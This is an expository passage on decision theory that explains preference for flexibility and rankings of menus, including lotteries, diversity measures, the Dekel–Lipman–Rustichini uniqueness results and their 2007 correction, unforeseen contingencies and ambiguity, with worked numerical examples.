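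With more options, the test is stricter than submodularity. Ammann and Puppe (2025) state the general result in *Preference diversity*. If a measure gives the empty set the value 0, all its weights, including that of the full set, are nonnegative exactly when the measure is monotone and "totally submodular". Total submodularity is a family of conditions that starts with ordinary submodularity. Under the next condition, adding one dish to a menu may reduce the gain from another, but this reduction must not grow as the menu grows. The example with values 4, 5, 6 and 6 fails this condition, because adding b to {a} doesn't reduce the gain from d, but adding c to {a, b} reduces it by 1. Each set of three dishes therefore has a weight of −1.

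If a single dish is worth 3 instead of 4, the values become 3, 5, 6 and 6. The ranking is the same, but the gains are now 2, 1 and 0. Each pair of dishes has weight 1 and every other weight is 0, so the measure passes. Chateauneuf and colleagues used a rescaled, mirror-image version of this pair of measures, in which gains grow, to show that one ranking can have both kinds of representation.

Even a measure that passes does not determine the tastes. Six tastes, one for each set with a positive weight, can explain the values 3, 5 and 6. So can three tastes that rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b from best to worst, with utilities 2, 1 and 0 in each case. The numbers determine how much weight each set has, but not which sets belong to the same taste.

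### Gambles over menus

An observer who sees only choices can still obtain meaningful numbers if the choices involve gambles. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, considers a person who ranks what the statistician Leonard Savage called *acts*. Here an act assigns a menu to each state of the outside world, such as the steakhouse if it rains and the chicken shop if it doesn't. If her ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, she behaves as if she had probabilities for the weather and maximized the expected value of some measure v of menus. Her choices determine v except for its zero point and unit. Changing either doesn't affect the signs of the weights, so the test has a definite answer.

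Nehring characterizes ranking by the expected best choice with an axiom, *indirect stochastic dominance*. Under this axiom, one act is at least as good as another if, for every set A of options, it is at least as likely to provide a menu containing at least one option from A. Nehring describes this as a preference for "more opportunities in expectation".

The formula with weights shows why this axiom is the right one. The expected value of an act is a constant plus the sum, over all sets A, of λ(A) times the probability that the menu meets A. If the weights are nonnegative, raising these probabilities cannot lower the value. If some weight is negative, some pair of acts violates the axiom.

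For example, suppose a restaurant always serves pasta and tosses a coin to decide what to add. The first policy adds steak on heads and chicken on tails. The second adds both on heads and neither on tails. Each dish is equally likely to be available under either policy. The chance that at least one dish from a set is available differs only for {steak, chicken}, where it is 1 under the first policy and 1/2 under the second. The axiom therefore requires the diner to like the first policy at least as much.

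If menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 3, 5 and 6, the first policy is worth 5 and the second is worth 4.5, as the axiom requires. If they are worth 0, 1 and 3, the first policy is worth 1 and the second is worth 1.5, which violates the axiom. The axiom is reasonable for a diner who will eat only one dish, because when steak and chicken are both on the menu, one of them will go uneaten. But a diner who wants to eat them together has good reason to reject it.

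### The same formula for biodiversity

The weights can come from the values of attributes rather than from tastes. *A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) defines the diversity of a set of species as the total value of the attributes that at least one species in the set has, counting each attribute once. This is the same formula as before, except that A is now the set of species with a given attribute instead of an upper level set.

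Their handbook chapter uses the example of whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. Suppose being a mammal has weight 1, the attributes unique to whales have a total weight of 1, those unique to rhinos 1, and those unique to sharks 2. Each species alone then has a diversity of 2. Whales and sharks together have 4, but whales and rhinos have only 3 because both are mammals, so as options on a menu, rhinos would be a partial substitute for whales.

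Expected best choice and diversity differ in the constant. An empty set of species has a diversity of 0, so the constant, which is the weight of an attribute shared by every species, must also be nonnegative. For menus, it can be negative. For example, if sets of one, two and three items have values 1, 2 and 2, each pair has weight 1 and the constant is −1. These values can come from an expected best choice, because utilities can be negative, but not from a diversity measure of this kind.

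Conservation also adds uncertainty about which options will survive. The expected gain from saving a species is the sum of its attributes' weights, each multiplied by the probability that no other surviving species has that attribute. Nehring and Puppe compare saving a rhino species with saving a unique local species that has many fairly distant relatives. Saving the local species brings the larger gain at first. But all rhino species are endangered, so a surviving rhino species may eventually be the only one left with the attributes that rhinos share. The right choice depends partly on how heavily one discounts the future.

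Assessing all these weights is a large task, since n species have 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, or 1,023 for ten species. It would be easier to assess only how much each species adds to each other one, which takes 90 numbers for ten species. This works, for example, if dishes can be arranged by spiciness so that every upper level set is an unbroken stretch of the line. That happens if, in each mood, the person has an ideal spiciness and likes dishes less the further they are from it on either side. The value of a menu is then the value of its mildest dish plus what each further dish adds to the next milder one on the menu.

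The values of menus with one or two items do not generally determine the values of larger menus. For example, the values 3, 5 and 6 for menus of one, two and three items pass the test, and so do 3, 5 and 7. In the first case, all three pairs have positive weight, so the attributes form a cycle in which any two options share something that the third lacks. Nehring and Puppe prove that if the attributes contain no such cycle among three or more objects, pairwise dissimilarities determine diversity, and greater dissimilarity always increases it. Under a mild regularity condition, both hold only in this case.

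Other measures of diversity have a different form. According to Nehring and Puppe, a general rule that the economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1992 allows an object to add more diversity to a set than to a smaller set it contains, which violates submodularity. Ecologists' indices based on population shares measure how evenly a population divides into types, so they can even fall when more animals of an already common species arrive.

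### Complementary resources

Resources are often more valuable in combination. Suppose a camper has bread and may also get a pan and a stove. Cold bread is worth 1 to her and fried bread is worth 3, but frying requires both the pan and the stove. Adding the pan to the bread alone gains nothing, while adding it to the bread and the stove gains 2. If one treats the three resources as options on a menu, the camper's valuation violates submodularity. It also violates ordinal submodularity, so no other numbers for the same ranking would satisfy submodularity.

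The problem is that she chooses a plan that may use several resources, not a single resource from the list. Her options are "eat the bread cold" and "fry the bread", and a set of resources gives her the menu of all the plans it makes possible. If she has bread and only a pan or only a stove, her menu has just the cold plan, but with all three resources it has both. The value of a menu is the expected value of the best plan on it, and the gain from adding any one plan never grows as the menu grows. The complementarity arises when resources are turned into plans, because combining two sets of resources can make possible a plan that neither set allows by itself.

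Almost any valuation of resources can arise in this way, even without uncertainty about tastes. Suppose a measure of sets of resources is monotone, and for each set there is one plan that needs exactly those resources and has the same value as the set. The best plan she can carry out with a set is then worth as much as the set, because by monotonicity no subset is worth more. The values 0, 1 and 3, which fail the test when the three items are the final options, are therefore possible for three tools.

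Resources can fail the test without being complementary. Suppose someone may take home up to three dishes, each worth 1 to her. Menus of one, two, three and four dishes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 3. Each value is 3 lower than the corresponding one in the failing values 4, 5, 6 and 6, and they fail for the same reason. The options here are whole trays of food rather than single dishes.

Since Edgeworth and Pareto, economists have described complementary goods as supermodular, meaning that the gain from adding a good never falls as the collection grows. In *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* (2006), Chambers and Echenique show that this property depends on the numbers assigned to collections rather than on their order, and that data on an individual's consumption cannot test it. The camper's ranking does rule out shrinking gains, but only because it includes a tie, since the pan is worthless to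 her without the stove.

Nehring and Puppe separate resources from final options in a similar way when they discuss keystone species, on which a whole ecosystem depends. Such a species can be valuable both for its own attributes and because it keeps other species alive. They include its support for other species in the survival probabilities, and use the diversity measure to value the set of species that survives.

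## Does a ranking of menus reveal which tastes are thought possible?

A ranking of menus of plain dishes generally does not reveal which tastes are thought possible. For example, several sets of tastes explain the ranking of a diner who always prefers a longer menu of the dishes a, b and c to a shorter one. With the *single-dish tastes*, she gets utility 1 from a different dish in each mood and 0 from the other two. With the *cyclic tastes*, she gets utilities 2, 1 and 0 from a, b and c in one mood, from b, c and a in another, and from c, a and b in the last. These two sets describe different people, because she is indifferent between two of the dishes in every single-dish mood but is never indifferent in a cyclic mood.

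Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) used this example in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*. All six tastes also explain the ranking, with values 4, 7 and 9 for menus of one, two and three dishes. Since the same ranking comes from three tastes and from a set of six that includes them, the size of the set does not measure anything about the person, including how uncertain she is about what she will want.

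### Putting lotteries on the menu

In their 2001 article, Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by letting menus contain lotteries. A lottery gives the diner each dish with a stated probability, so ½a + ½c is a fair coin toss between a and c. She picks a menu now, learns her taste, picks a lottery from the menu, and only then finds out which dish she gets. Each possible taste must be an *expected-utility taste*, which values a lottery β at the average utility of its dishes, weighted by their probabilities:

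U(β, s) = Σ_b β(b) · U(b, s)

Would she like ½a + ½c added to a menu with two items, a and ½b + ½c?

| Utilities of a, b, c | Best in {a, ½b + ½c} | Best with ½a + ½c added |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total, single-dish tastes | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total, cyclic tastes | 4.5 | 5 |

The extra lottery, the toss between a and c, doesn't improve the menu for a diner with the single-dish tastes, but it does for a diner with the cyclic tastes. She would choose it when c is her favorite and a comes second. In that mood, a gives her 1, the toss between b and c gives her 1 on average, and the toss between a and c gives her 1.5 on average. A diner with the single-dish tastes never has a second favorite, so at least one of the other two items is always as good for her as the toss between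 a and c.

This one choice distinguishes two explanations that no choice between plain menus could. More generally, if finitely many expected-utility tastes can explain a ranking of menus of lotteries, no other set of expected-utility tastes can, provided that every taste in the set matters to some choice.

Dekel and colleagues argue that a restaurant menu can be treated as a menu of lotteries, though this may seem artificial. Diners care about spices, temperature and texture, and the name of a dish only makes some combinations of these more likely than others. They concede that the probabilities would then be the diner's own rather than stated ones.

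### Conditions on the ranking

Write x ≻ y if the diner strictly prefers menu x to menu y, x ~ y if she is indifferent, and x ≽ y if one or the other holds. To mix two menus, take every pair of lotteries with one from each menu, and mix each pair in the same proportion:

λx + (1 − λ)z = { λβ + (1 − λ)γ : β in x, γ in z }

For example, an equal mixture of the menu {steak, chicken} with the menu {pasta} contains two lotteries, a toss between steak and pasta and a toss between chicken and pasta. The *convex hull* of a menu, conv(x), contains every lottery she could produce by randomizing among the items in x. With this notation, the main conditions are:

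| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | x ≽ y or y ≽ x; if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z | She can compare all menus, and her comparisons are transitive |
| Continuity | { y : y ≻ x } and { y : x ≻ y } are open | Small enough changes to a menu do not overturn a strict preference |
| Nontriviality | x ≻ y for some x and y | She is not indifferent among all menus |
| Indifference to randomization | x ~ conv(x) | Permission to toss coins among the items is worth nothing |
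| Independence | if x ≻ y, then λx + (1 − λ)z ≻ λy + (1 − λ)z, for 0 < λ ≤ 1 | Mixing both menus with a third does not change which is better |
| Monotonicity | if x contains y, then x ≽ y | Extra options never hurt |

Defining continuity requires a distance between menus. Under the *Hausdorff distance*, two menus are within ε of each other if every lottery in either menu is at most ε from some lottery in the other.

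Indifference to randomization is a mild condition for someone with expected-utility tastes. Once she knows her taste, a mixture of two lotteries gives her an average of their utilities, so it cannot be better than both.

Independence is stronger, and Dekel and colleagues defend it in two steps. Suppose she prefers {steak, chicken} to another menu, y, and someone offers to toss a coin now. If it lands heads, she gets whichever of these two menus she chose. If it lands tails, she gets the pasta menu. Her choice doesn't affect the tails outcome, so she should still choose {steak, chicken}.

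The mixed menu moves the coin toss to after she orders. She chooses between "steak if heads, pasta if tails" and "chicken if heads, pasta if tails". If her taste follows expected utility, she will pick the one with steak exactly when she prefers steak to chicken. She therefore gets the same dishes with the same probabilities as when the toss came first, and has no reason to value the two arrangements differently. This argument requires her to be confident that her later taste will follow expected utility, but she needn't be able to say what would make her prefer one dish to the other.

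Independence and continuity together imply indifference to randomization, which means that she is indifferent between a menu and its convex hull. For a menu of two lotteries, the hull is the line segment between them. An equal mixture of the menu with its hull consists of the two halves of this segment, which together are the hull. An equal mixture of the hull with itself is also the hull. If she strictly preferred either the menu or its hull to the other, independence would require her to strictly prefer one of these mixtures to the other, but they are the same set. The argument extends to menus of k lotteries if the menu has weight 1/k in its mixture with the hull, and to infinite menus by continuity.

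### What each representation determines

Dekel and colleagues consider three kinds of representation. In all of them, the tastes are expected-utility tastes, and an aggregator computes a menu's value using only the best utility the menu offers under each taste. Every taste must also be *relevant*, meaning that the decision maker ranks some two menus differently even though they offer the same best utility under every other taste. Without this requirement, one could always add tastes that have no effect on the aggregator's output.

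| Representation | Aggregator | Conditions besides weak order, continuity and nontriviality | What is unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | any that makes the value continuous | indifference to randomization | the set of tastes, and essentially the aggregator |
| Ordinal | strictly increasing | monotonicity, and independence for menus where one contains the other | the same, and no other set of tastes with a strictly increasing aggregator is smaller |
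| Additive | a weighted sum or integral | independence, and a stronger form of continuity unless the ranking is monotone | the same, and also the additive form and the sign of each weight |

The aggregator is "essentially" unique because some changes leave the ranking of menus the same. These include listing the tastes in another order, doubling the utilities under one taste and having the aggregator halve them again, and applying any increasing function to the final values. If the set of tastes is infinite, it is unique up to its limit points. The weak and additive forms do not require monotonicity, so the framework also covers people who sometimes prefer smaller menus.

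If a person's ranking of plain menus is monotone but violates ordinal submodularity, she cannot be averaging over her tastes. If it satisfies both conditions, she may be averaging or preparing for the worst, and the ranking cannot show which. With lotteries and expected-utility tastes, the aggregator is unique, so her choices can show which. Suppose a diner has one taste that gives steak utility 1 and chicken 0, and another that gives the reverse. If she values each menu by its worst case, steak alone and chicken alone are each worth 0, but a coin toss between them is worth 0.5, so she would rather commit to the toss than to either dish. Someone who averages would never prefer the toss to both dishes, because it is worth exactly the average of the two to her.

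Dekel and colleagues give a subtler example. There are three tastes, one for each of the dishes a, b and c, and each gives utility 2 to its own dish and 1 to the others (these utilities reproduce their result). A, B and C are the highest utilities a menu offers under the three tastes, and the menu's value is A × B + C. Single dishes are then worth 3, a menu of a and c or of b and c is worth 4, a menu of a and b is worth 5, and the full menu is worth 6. A sum over three different tastes, with utilities (3, 0, 1), (0, 3, 1) and (4, 4, 5) for a, b and c, gives these menus the values 7, 9, 10 and 11. The order is the same, so choices between menus without lotteries cannot distinguish the product from the sum. But under the product, a coin toss between a and b is worth 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25, while each dish alone is worth 3, and no sum of expected-utility tastes can produce that preference.

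### The geometry of menus

Lotteries over three dishes form a triangle, with a dish at each corner. A menu is a set of points in the triangle, and indifference to randomization lets us replace it with its convex hull, so a few separate points become a solid polygon. An expected-utility taste corresponds to a direction across the triangle. Lotteries that are equally good under that taste lie on the same straight line, and all such lines are parallel. The best item on a menu is the polygon's furthest point in the taste's direction.

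The *support function* of a menu records how far the menu reaches in each direction. Let s be a list of utilities, one for each dish, and let β·s be the expected utility of the lottery β. Then

σ(s) = max { β·s : β in x }

Adding a constant to all utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change which lottery is best. One can therefore consider only lists of utilities whose entries sum to 0 and whose squared entries sum to 1, so that each taste appears once.

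The support function σ of a closed, convex menu determines the menu, which consists of all lotteries β with β·s ≤ σ(s) for every s. A ranking of such menus is therefore also a ranking of support functions. If one menu contains another, its support function is at least as high everywhere. The support function of a mixture of two menus is the same mixture of their support functions, because the best item on the mixed menu mixes the best items of the original menus.

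This leads to the additive formula. Under independence, one can choose values so that a mixture of menus is worth the same mixture of their values. The value is then linear in the support function. If small changes in that function have proportionately limited effects, a standard result in analysis, the Riesz representation theorem, turns the linear value into an integral:

V(x) = ∫ σ(s) μ(ds)

The measure μ gives each direction a weight, and with finitely many tastes the integral is a sum. For the diner who will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, the sum is 0.9 times the highest chance of steak on the menu plus 0.1 times the highest chance of chicken. A menu with two options, steak for certain or a coin toss between steak and chicken, is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 to her.

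The geometry also shows why the tastes are unique. Suppose one of two explanations of the same ranking includes a taste t that the other lacks. Draw a menu whose boundary has one straight side for each taste in either explanation, then remove the side for t so that the menu extends to where the neighboring sides meet. The best utility rises under t and stays the same under every other taste. The explanation without t therefore makes the two menus equally good. Since both explanations represent the same ranking, the aggregator in the explanation with t must also give the two menus the same value, despite the improvement under t. Dekel and colleagues show that essentially every case in which only t matters has this form, so t is never relevant, which contradicts the requirement that every taste be relevant.

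Kreps's construction for plain dishes uses the same idea. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique observe that the convex hull is a closure operator, like the one Kreps derived from ties between menus. A closed, convex menu is the overlap of regions on one side of a straight line, each containing the lotteries that one taste ranks no higher than a given level. Plain dishes have no straight lines between them, so they use all possible rankings of the dishes in place of directions. They also extend the indifference between a menu and its convex hull to indifference between a menu and its closure under any closure operator.

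### Who is more uncertain?

Once the set of tastes is unique, it can be used to measure uncertainty. Dekel and colleagues call Beth *more uncertain* than Ann if adding options to a menu makes a difference to Beth whenever it does to Ann. They prove that Beth's set of tastes then includes all of Ann's, up to limit points if the sets are infinite. If adding options makes a menu better for Beth whenever it does for Ann, then every taste that makes Ann value flexibility also makes Beth value it.

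This comparison concerns which tastes a person thinks possible, not how likely she thinks they are. Suppose Ann expects to want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, while Beth thinks the two are equally likely. Under the definition of Dekel and colleagues, they are equally uncertain because the same additions to a menu matter to both, although most people would call Beth more uncertain. If Beth also thinks she might want pasta most, her set of possible tastes includes all of Ann's and one more, so she is more uncertain. If each allows for a taste that the other excludes, neither is more uncertain, even if one has many more possible tastes.

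### How much depends on expected utility?

The ranking reveals a unique set of tastes only because the theorist assumes that they all follow expected utility. A different restriction can lead to a different set. Nehring's model with gambles over menus also has a unique set of tastes, but each taste divides the options into just two classes, and the set is typically not the smallest possible.

Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that expected-utility tastes can be misleading. Suppose a diner has no doubts about her future taste and cares only about predictability. She values a lottery over steak and chicken by the probability of the more likely dish, so steak and chicken are each worth 1, and a fair coin toss between them is worth 0.5. A menu is worth as much to her as its best item, so she places no value on flexibility. Her taste is not an expected-utility taste, because the toss would then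 be worth 1. Yet her ranking has a weak representation with one taste for steak, one for chicken, and the maximum as its aggregator. An observer who took those two tastes literally would conclude that she is unsure what she will want.

Suppose a strictly increasing aggregator and finitely many expected-utility tastes explain a ranking. Any explanation that uses a strictly increasing aggregator and a different set of tastes then needs more tastes. To see why it needs at least as many, pick a lottery that gives every dish some chance and, for one of the expected-utility tastes, form the menu of all lotteries no better than this one. Adding any other lottery improves the menu. A rival explanation with finitely many tastes can reproduce this only if, under one of its tastes, the menu contains every lottery up to some level of utility. Each expected-utility taste gives a different menu, so each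 requires a separate taste in the rival explanation.

Research on what people later choose from menus also shows that uniqueness can depend on fine details of the assumed preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if all tastes follow expected utility, how often a person chooses different lotteries determines the distribution of her tastes. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin 2026) shows that this result still holds under disappointment aversion, in which one additional number describes how differently a person weighs prizes above and below the lottery's value. The result fails for the wider class of "betweenness" preferences, whose indifference lines are straight but need not be parallel. For weighted expected utility, which lies within that class, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. Lin studies choices from menus rather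 than rankings of them, but both kinds of proof start from straight indifference lines, and his results show that straight lines alone do not guarantee that choice frequencies determine a unique distribution.

### The 2007 correction

Two of the theorems in the 2001 article were wrong as stated. Dekel and colleagues gave counterexamples and corrected both theorems in a corrigendum written with Todd Sarver.

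The first error concerned the ordinal representation. The original version of independence for menus where one contains the other covered only strict preferences: if adding options improves a menu, the larger menu is still better after both are mixed with a third. Jacob Sagi found a ranking that satisfies this and the other conditions but has no ordinal representation. In his example, one taste gives a, b and c utilities 0, 0 and 2, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 2. A menu's value is its best utility under the first taste multiplied by its best utility under the second. So {a} is worth 0 × 0 = 0 and {a, b} is worth 0 × 1 = 0. The menus tie even though adding b is an improvement under the second taste, whereas a strictly increasing aggregator would rank {a, b} higher.

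Requiring that mixing also preserve ties fixes the problem. Sagi's ranking fails this requirement because {a} and {a, b} are tied, but an equal mixture of {a} with {c} is worth 1 × 1 = 1, while an equal mixture of {a, b} with {c} is worth 1 × 1.5 = 1.5.

The other error was in the proof of the additive theorem. Christopher Chambers pointed out that the proof relied on an unjustified continuity assumption. The additive form requires the value of menus to be *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that for some fixed number N,

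V(y) − V(x) ≤ N · (distance between x and y)

for all menus x and y. Ordinary continuity ensures only that the difference in value shrinks to zero as the menus approach each other, but not how fast.

The counterexample uses a direction s\* and an infinite sequence of directions s₁, s₂, s₃, …, where sₙ is at distance 1/n² from s\*. The value of a menu is the sum of the differences σ(sₙ) − σ(s\*). Each difference is at most 1/n² in size, so the sum is finite, and the resulting ranking satisfies independence and continuity. Extending a suitable menu by a tiny amount ε in the direction s\* lowers the difference by ε for every sₙ in which the menu reaches no further than before, and raises it for none. As ε shrinks, the number of such directions grows without limit. The loss in value therefore becomes an ever larger multiple of ε, and no N is large enough. In effect, the formula puts infinite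 negative weight on s\* and offsets it with infinite positive weight on the directions nearby, which no measure with finite weights can reproduce.

Dekel and colleagues added a condition on the ranking that is equivalent to Lipschitz continuity, given the other conditions. It requires that one can always offset a small difference between two menus by mixing a good menu into one and a bad menu into the other, in a proportion no larger than a fixed multiple of the difference. The condition is unnecessary if there are finitely many tastes.

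If more options never hurt, the theorem for the expected best choice needs no special continuity condition. A ranking of menus of lotteries has an additive representation with a positive measure if and only if it satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality, independence and monotonicity. Under monotonicity, a higher support function never has a lower value. Any function on the directions is at most its largest absolute value everywhere, so the value assigned to it is at most that number times the value assigned to the constant function 1. This is the bound the original proof lacked.

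The measure is positive because a patch of negative weight would make some menu worse than a smaller one it contains. The support functions of the two menus would differ only on that patch. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) uses a similar argument in a model where the integral is over probability distributions instead of tastes. Every nonnegative function made of finitely many flat pieces is proportional to the difference between the support functions of some finite menu and one of its subsets. If extra options never hurt, the integral of every such function must therefore be at least zero.

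### Tastes as unforeseen contingencies

Kreps widened the theory's interpretation in 1992. *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* uses it to model someone who knows that she has not thought of everything that might happen. An unforeseen contingency differs from an event that she has considered and given probability zero. If she had not thought of an event, hearing that it might or might not happen can change her decision, as Dekel and colleagues explain in their 1998 survey. Their example is the choice between long-term and short-term contracts. A short contract is attractive partly because the near future is easier to foresee, but parties who gave distant surprises probability zero would see no such advantage.

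Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty assumes that a person starts with a complete list of possible states of the world and knows what each action would lead to in each state. The survey shows how this assumption can fail, using the example of someone who can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti, and who has thought only about whether it will rain. The investment pays 10 normally and loses 100 if there is a revolution. Since she has not considered a revolution, her two states, rain and no rain, do not determine what the investment will pay.

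Kreps's approach is to ask how much flexibility she wants after she has planned for everything she can list. Suppose a diner can commit herself to soup if it rains and salad if it doesn't. If she would pay to keep both dishes available on rainy days, she must expect something besides the weather to affect what she wants. A contract f gives her a menu f(r) for each contingency r that she can list, and its value has the form

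V(f) = Σᵣ Σₛ max { U(z, s, r) : z in f(r) }

The tastes s represent everything missing from her list. The theorist infers these tastes from her wish for flexibility, and neither of them has to describe the events that would produce each taste.

The formula describes a person who knows every way she might come to feel about her options. If she really foresees all of that, it is unclear in what sense anything is unforeseen. Dekel and colleagues raise this objection themselves. She may actually think in terms of possible future utilities, in which case she arguably has no unforeseen contingencies, or she may only behave as if she thought this way. They leave both possibilities open and therefore prefer the term "subjective contingencies".

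It matters for contracts whether people know the possible payoffs or only behave as if they do. Maskin and Tirole showed that if the parties know which payoffs are possible, it does not matter that they cannot describe the physical events that would produce them, because a suitable mechanism can still get them to reveal what happened. People who only behave as if they had a list of payoffs could not use such a mechanism. But the ranking of menus is the same in either case, so we cannot use it to distinguish the two kinds of people.

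Dekel and colleagues also note that their model assumes the person knows every action that will be available. They considered this the most interesting assumption to relax, since in practice failing to foresee something often means not realizing that an action is possible. More generally, they called for an example of a reasonable response to unforeseen contingencies that their conditions rule out. Against Savage's theory, Daniel Ellsberg had produced such an example, in which sensible people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones.

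### When the tastes themselves are ambiguous

Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007) argue in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity* that a person who knows that her picture of the future leaves out details has a reason to violate the independence axiom.

They object to the step that treats a coin toss now as being as good as a coin toss after she orders. Such a person may act as if a malevolent nature will fill in the missing details after she has made her choice. If she commits to either steak or chicken, nature can arrange things so that her choice is a bad one. A toss after nature moves gives her some protection, since the details that spoil the steak may leave the chicken unharmed, but an earlier toss gives her none, because nature sees the result. She may therefore be indifferent between committing to steak and committing to chicken, but strictly prefer committing to a late toss between them.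 Under independence, all three would be equally good.

Epstein and colleagues developed two models of this behavior. In the model with *ambiguous probabilities*, she expects to learn her taste before she chooses from the menu, but she has a whole set Π of probability distributions over her tastes instead of one. She values a menu by the least favorable of them:

V(x) = min over π in Π of Σₛ π(s) · max { U(β, s) : β in x }

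In the model with *lasting ambiguity*, she expects to learn only that her taste belongs to some set T. She then picks the lottery whose worst utility across T is highest:

V(x) = Σ_T μ(T) · max over β in x of min { U(β, s) : s in T }

Here μ(T) is the probability that she learns T. To compare the models, suppose one taste gives steak utility 1 and chicken 0, and another gives the reverse. In the model with ambiguous probabilities, let the chance of wanting steak be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. In the model with lasting ambiguity, suppose she orders without learning anything about which taste is hers.

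| Menu | Ambiguous probabilities | Lasting ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| steak | 0.25 | 0 |
| chicken | 0.25 | 0 |
| coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| steak and chicken | 1 | 0 |
| steak, chicken and coin toss | 1 | 0.5 |

In both models she prefers the toss to either dish, so both violate independence. The models differ on whether the toss is useful once steak and chicken are on the menu. It isn't useful if she will know her taste when she orders, and the ranking then satisfies indifference to randomization. But if she still won't know her taste, only the toss protects her against that uncertainty.

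In the model with ambiguous probabilities, the ranking still satisfies the conditions for a weak representation, so its set of expected-utility tastes remains unique up to limit points. It has an additive form only if one distribution is enough. When Π contains every possible distribution, she is the pessimist who judges each menu by the mood in which it is worth least to her. Epstein and colleagues found that the ranking does not determine Π, although there is always a smallest set that works. In the model with lasting ambiguity, indifference to randomization fails and the uniqueness theorem of Dekel and colleagues does not apply. The measure μ is still unique, but an observer must also see how she ranks gambles over menus to recover it. Both models assume that she is certain which outcome is worst, and the one with lasting ambiguity also assumes that she is certain which is best. Epstein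 and colleagues call the first assumption "excess baggage" and say that adding a known best outcome makes the problem somewhat worse.

Their examples make a persuasive case against independence but are less persuasive as evidence of unforeseen contingencies. A person who can list all her possible tastes, but is unsure how likely each one is, would have the same reason to hedge. The 1998 survey had anticipated this difficulty and suggested that there might be no formal way to distinguish unforeseen contingencies from this kind of uncertainty. Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, treat ambiguity as unknown probabilities and place models based on menus under "unawareness", where the list of possible events is incomplete. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, directly model decision makers who expect that they may learn things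 they cannot now imagine. Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, uses choices made over time to separate unforeseen events from events whose likelihood is ambiguous.

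## Can the probability of a taste be separated from its intensity?

A ranking of menus alone cannot separate a taste's probability from its intensity. A taste s affects the expected best choice only through the product of its probability and its utilities, π(s) · U(z, s), so halving the probability and doubling the utilities changes nothing. Sadowski (2013) shows in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that we can replace the probabilities π(s) with any other positive probabilities π̂(s) that add up to 1, and keep every menu's value the same by multiplying the utilities under each taste by π(s)/π̂(s).

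Ann again expects to want steak with probability 0.9 and Beth with probability 0.5, and each otherwise wants chicken. Ann gets utility 1 from whichever meal she wants, while Beth gets 1.8 from steak when she wants it and only 0.2 from chicken when she wants that. Both value steak alone at 0.9, chicken alone at 0.1 and the two together at 1, so no choice between menus can distinguish them. Yet Ann expects to order chicken one night in ten and would mind missing it as much as missing steak, while Beth expects to order it half the time and would hardly mind if the kitchen ran out.

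Dekel and colleagues showed that lotteries make the set of tastes unique, but lotteries don't separate a taste's probability from its intensity. A lottery over steak and chicken can show where pasta falls between them on a steak night, but it can't show whether the taste on a steak night is more intense than the taste on a chicken night, because doubling all of a taste's utilities doesn't change how it ranks lotteries. Requiring each taste's squared utilities to sum to 1 gives every taste the same size by convention, and its weight then combines probability and intensity. Gambles over menus fail for a similar reason, since they measure v, which contains only the products of probability and intensity.

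### A yardstick that is the same in every mood

One way to separate them is to use something whose value doesn't depend on mood. Suppose a dollar is equally useful to Ann on every night, and the same is true of Beth. Each has booked a table at a restaurant that serves both dishes, and today she can buy a coupon that takes a dollar off the steak. She will use it only on steak nights, so Ann would pay up to 90 cents and Beth up to 50, provided that a dollar is too little to change what they order. The most each would pay, in dollars, is her probability of wanting steak. Once the probabilities are known, the intensities can be worked out from the values of the menus.

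Dekel and colleagues suggested a remedy of this kind, and Sadowski credits Schenone with working it out in 2010. It assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Beth whichever dish she prefers that night. If money matters more to her on chicken nights, the price of her coupon again mixes a probability with an intensity. Krishna and Sadowski instead use a model with many periods, where a person's willingness to trade present against future satisfaction reveals her probabilities.

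### Using public events that shift the probabilities

Sadowski's own remedy uses events that everyone can observe. His example is a retailer who signs a contract with her supplier today and will order tomorrow. By then she will know whether demand is high or low, but the supplier won't. The contract can depend only on consumer confidence, which is public, so it gives her one menu of orders if confidence is high and another if it is low. She values a contract g at

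V(g) = Σᵢ φ(i) Σₛ πᵢ(s) · max { U(z, s) : z in g(i) }

Here φ(i) is the probability of confidence level i, and πᵢ(s) is the probability of demand s at that level. Confidence affects how likely each taste is but not the utilities under that taste.

To see how this separates the two, suppose confidence is equally likely to be high or low. At either level, the retailer can choose between a lottery with a 60 percent chance of a large order and one with a 20 percent chance, and otherwise she gets a small order. She will take the first lottery if demand is high and the second if it is low. Her choices between contracts then show two indifferences:

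- Raising the 60 percent to 65 when confidence is high is worth as much to her as raising it to 70 when confidence is low. Both changes help only if demand is high, so high demand must be twice as likely under high confidence.
- Cutting the 20 percent to 5 when confidence is high is worth as much as cutting it to 15 when confidence is low. Both changes help only if demand is low, so low demand must be a third as likely under high confidence.

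The only probabilities of high demand that fit both are 0.8 when confidence is high and 0.4 when it is low. The intensities follow from her trade-offs at a single level of confidence. If confidence is high and she values one extra point on the 60 percent as much as two points off the 20 percent, then getting the right order matters twice as much to her when demand is low, since 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.2 × 2 × 2.

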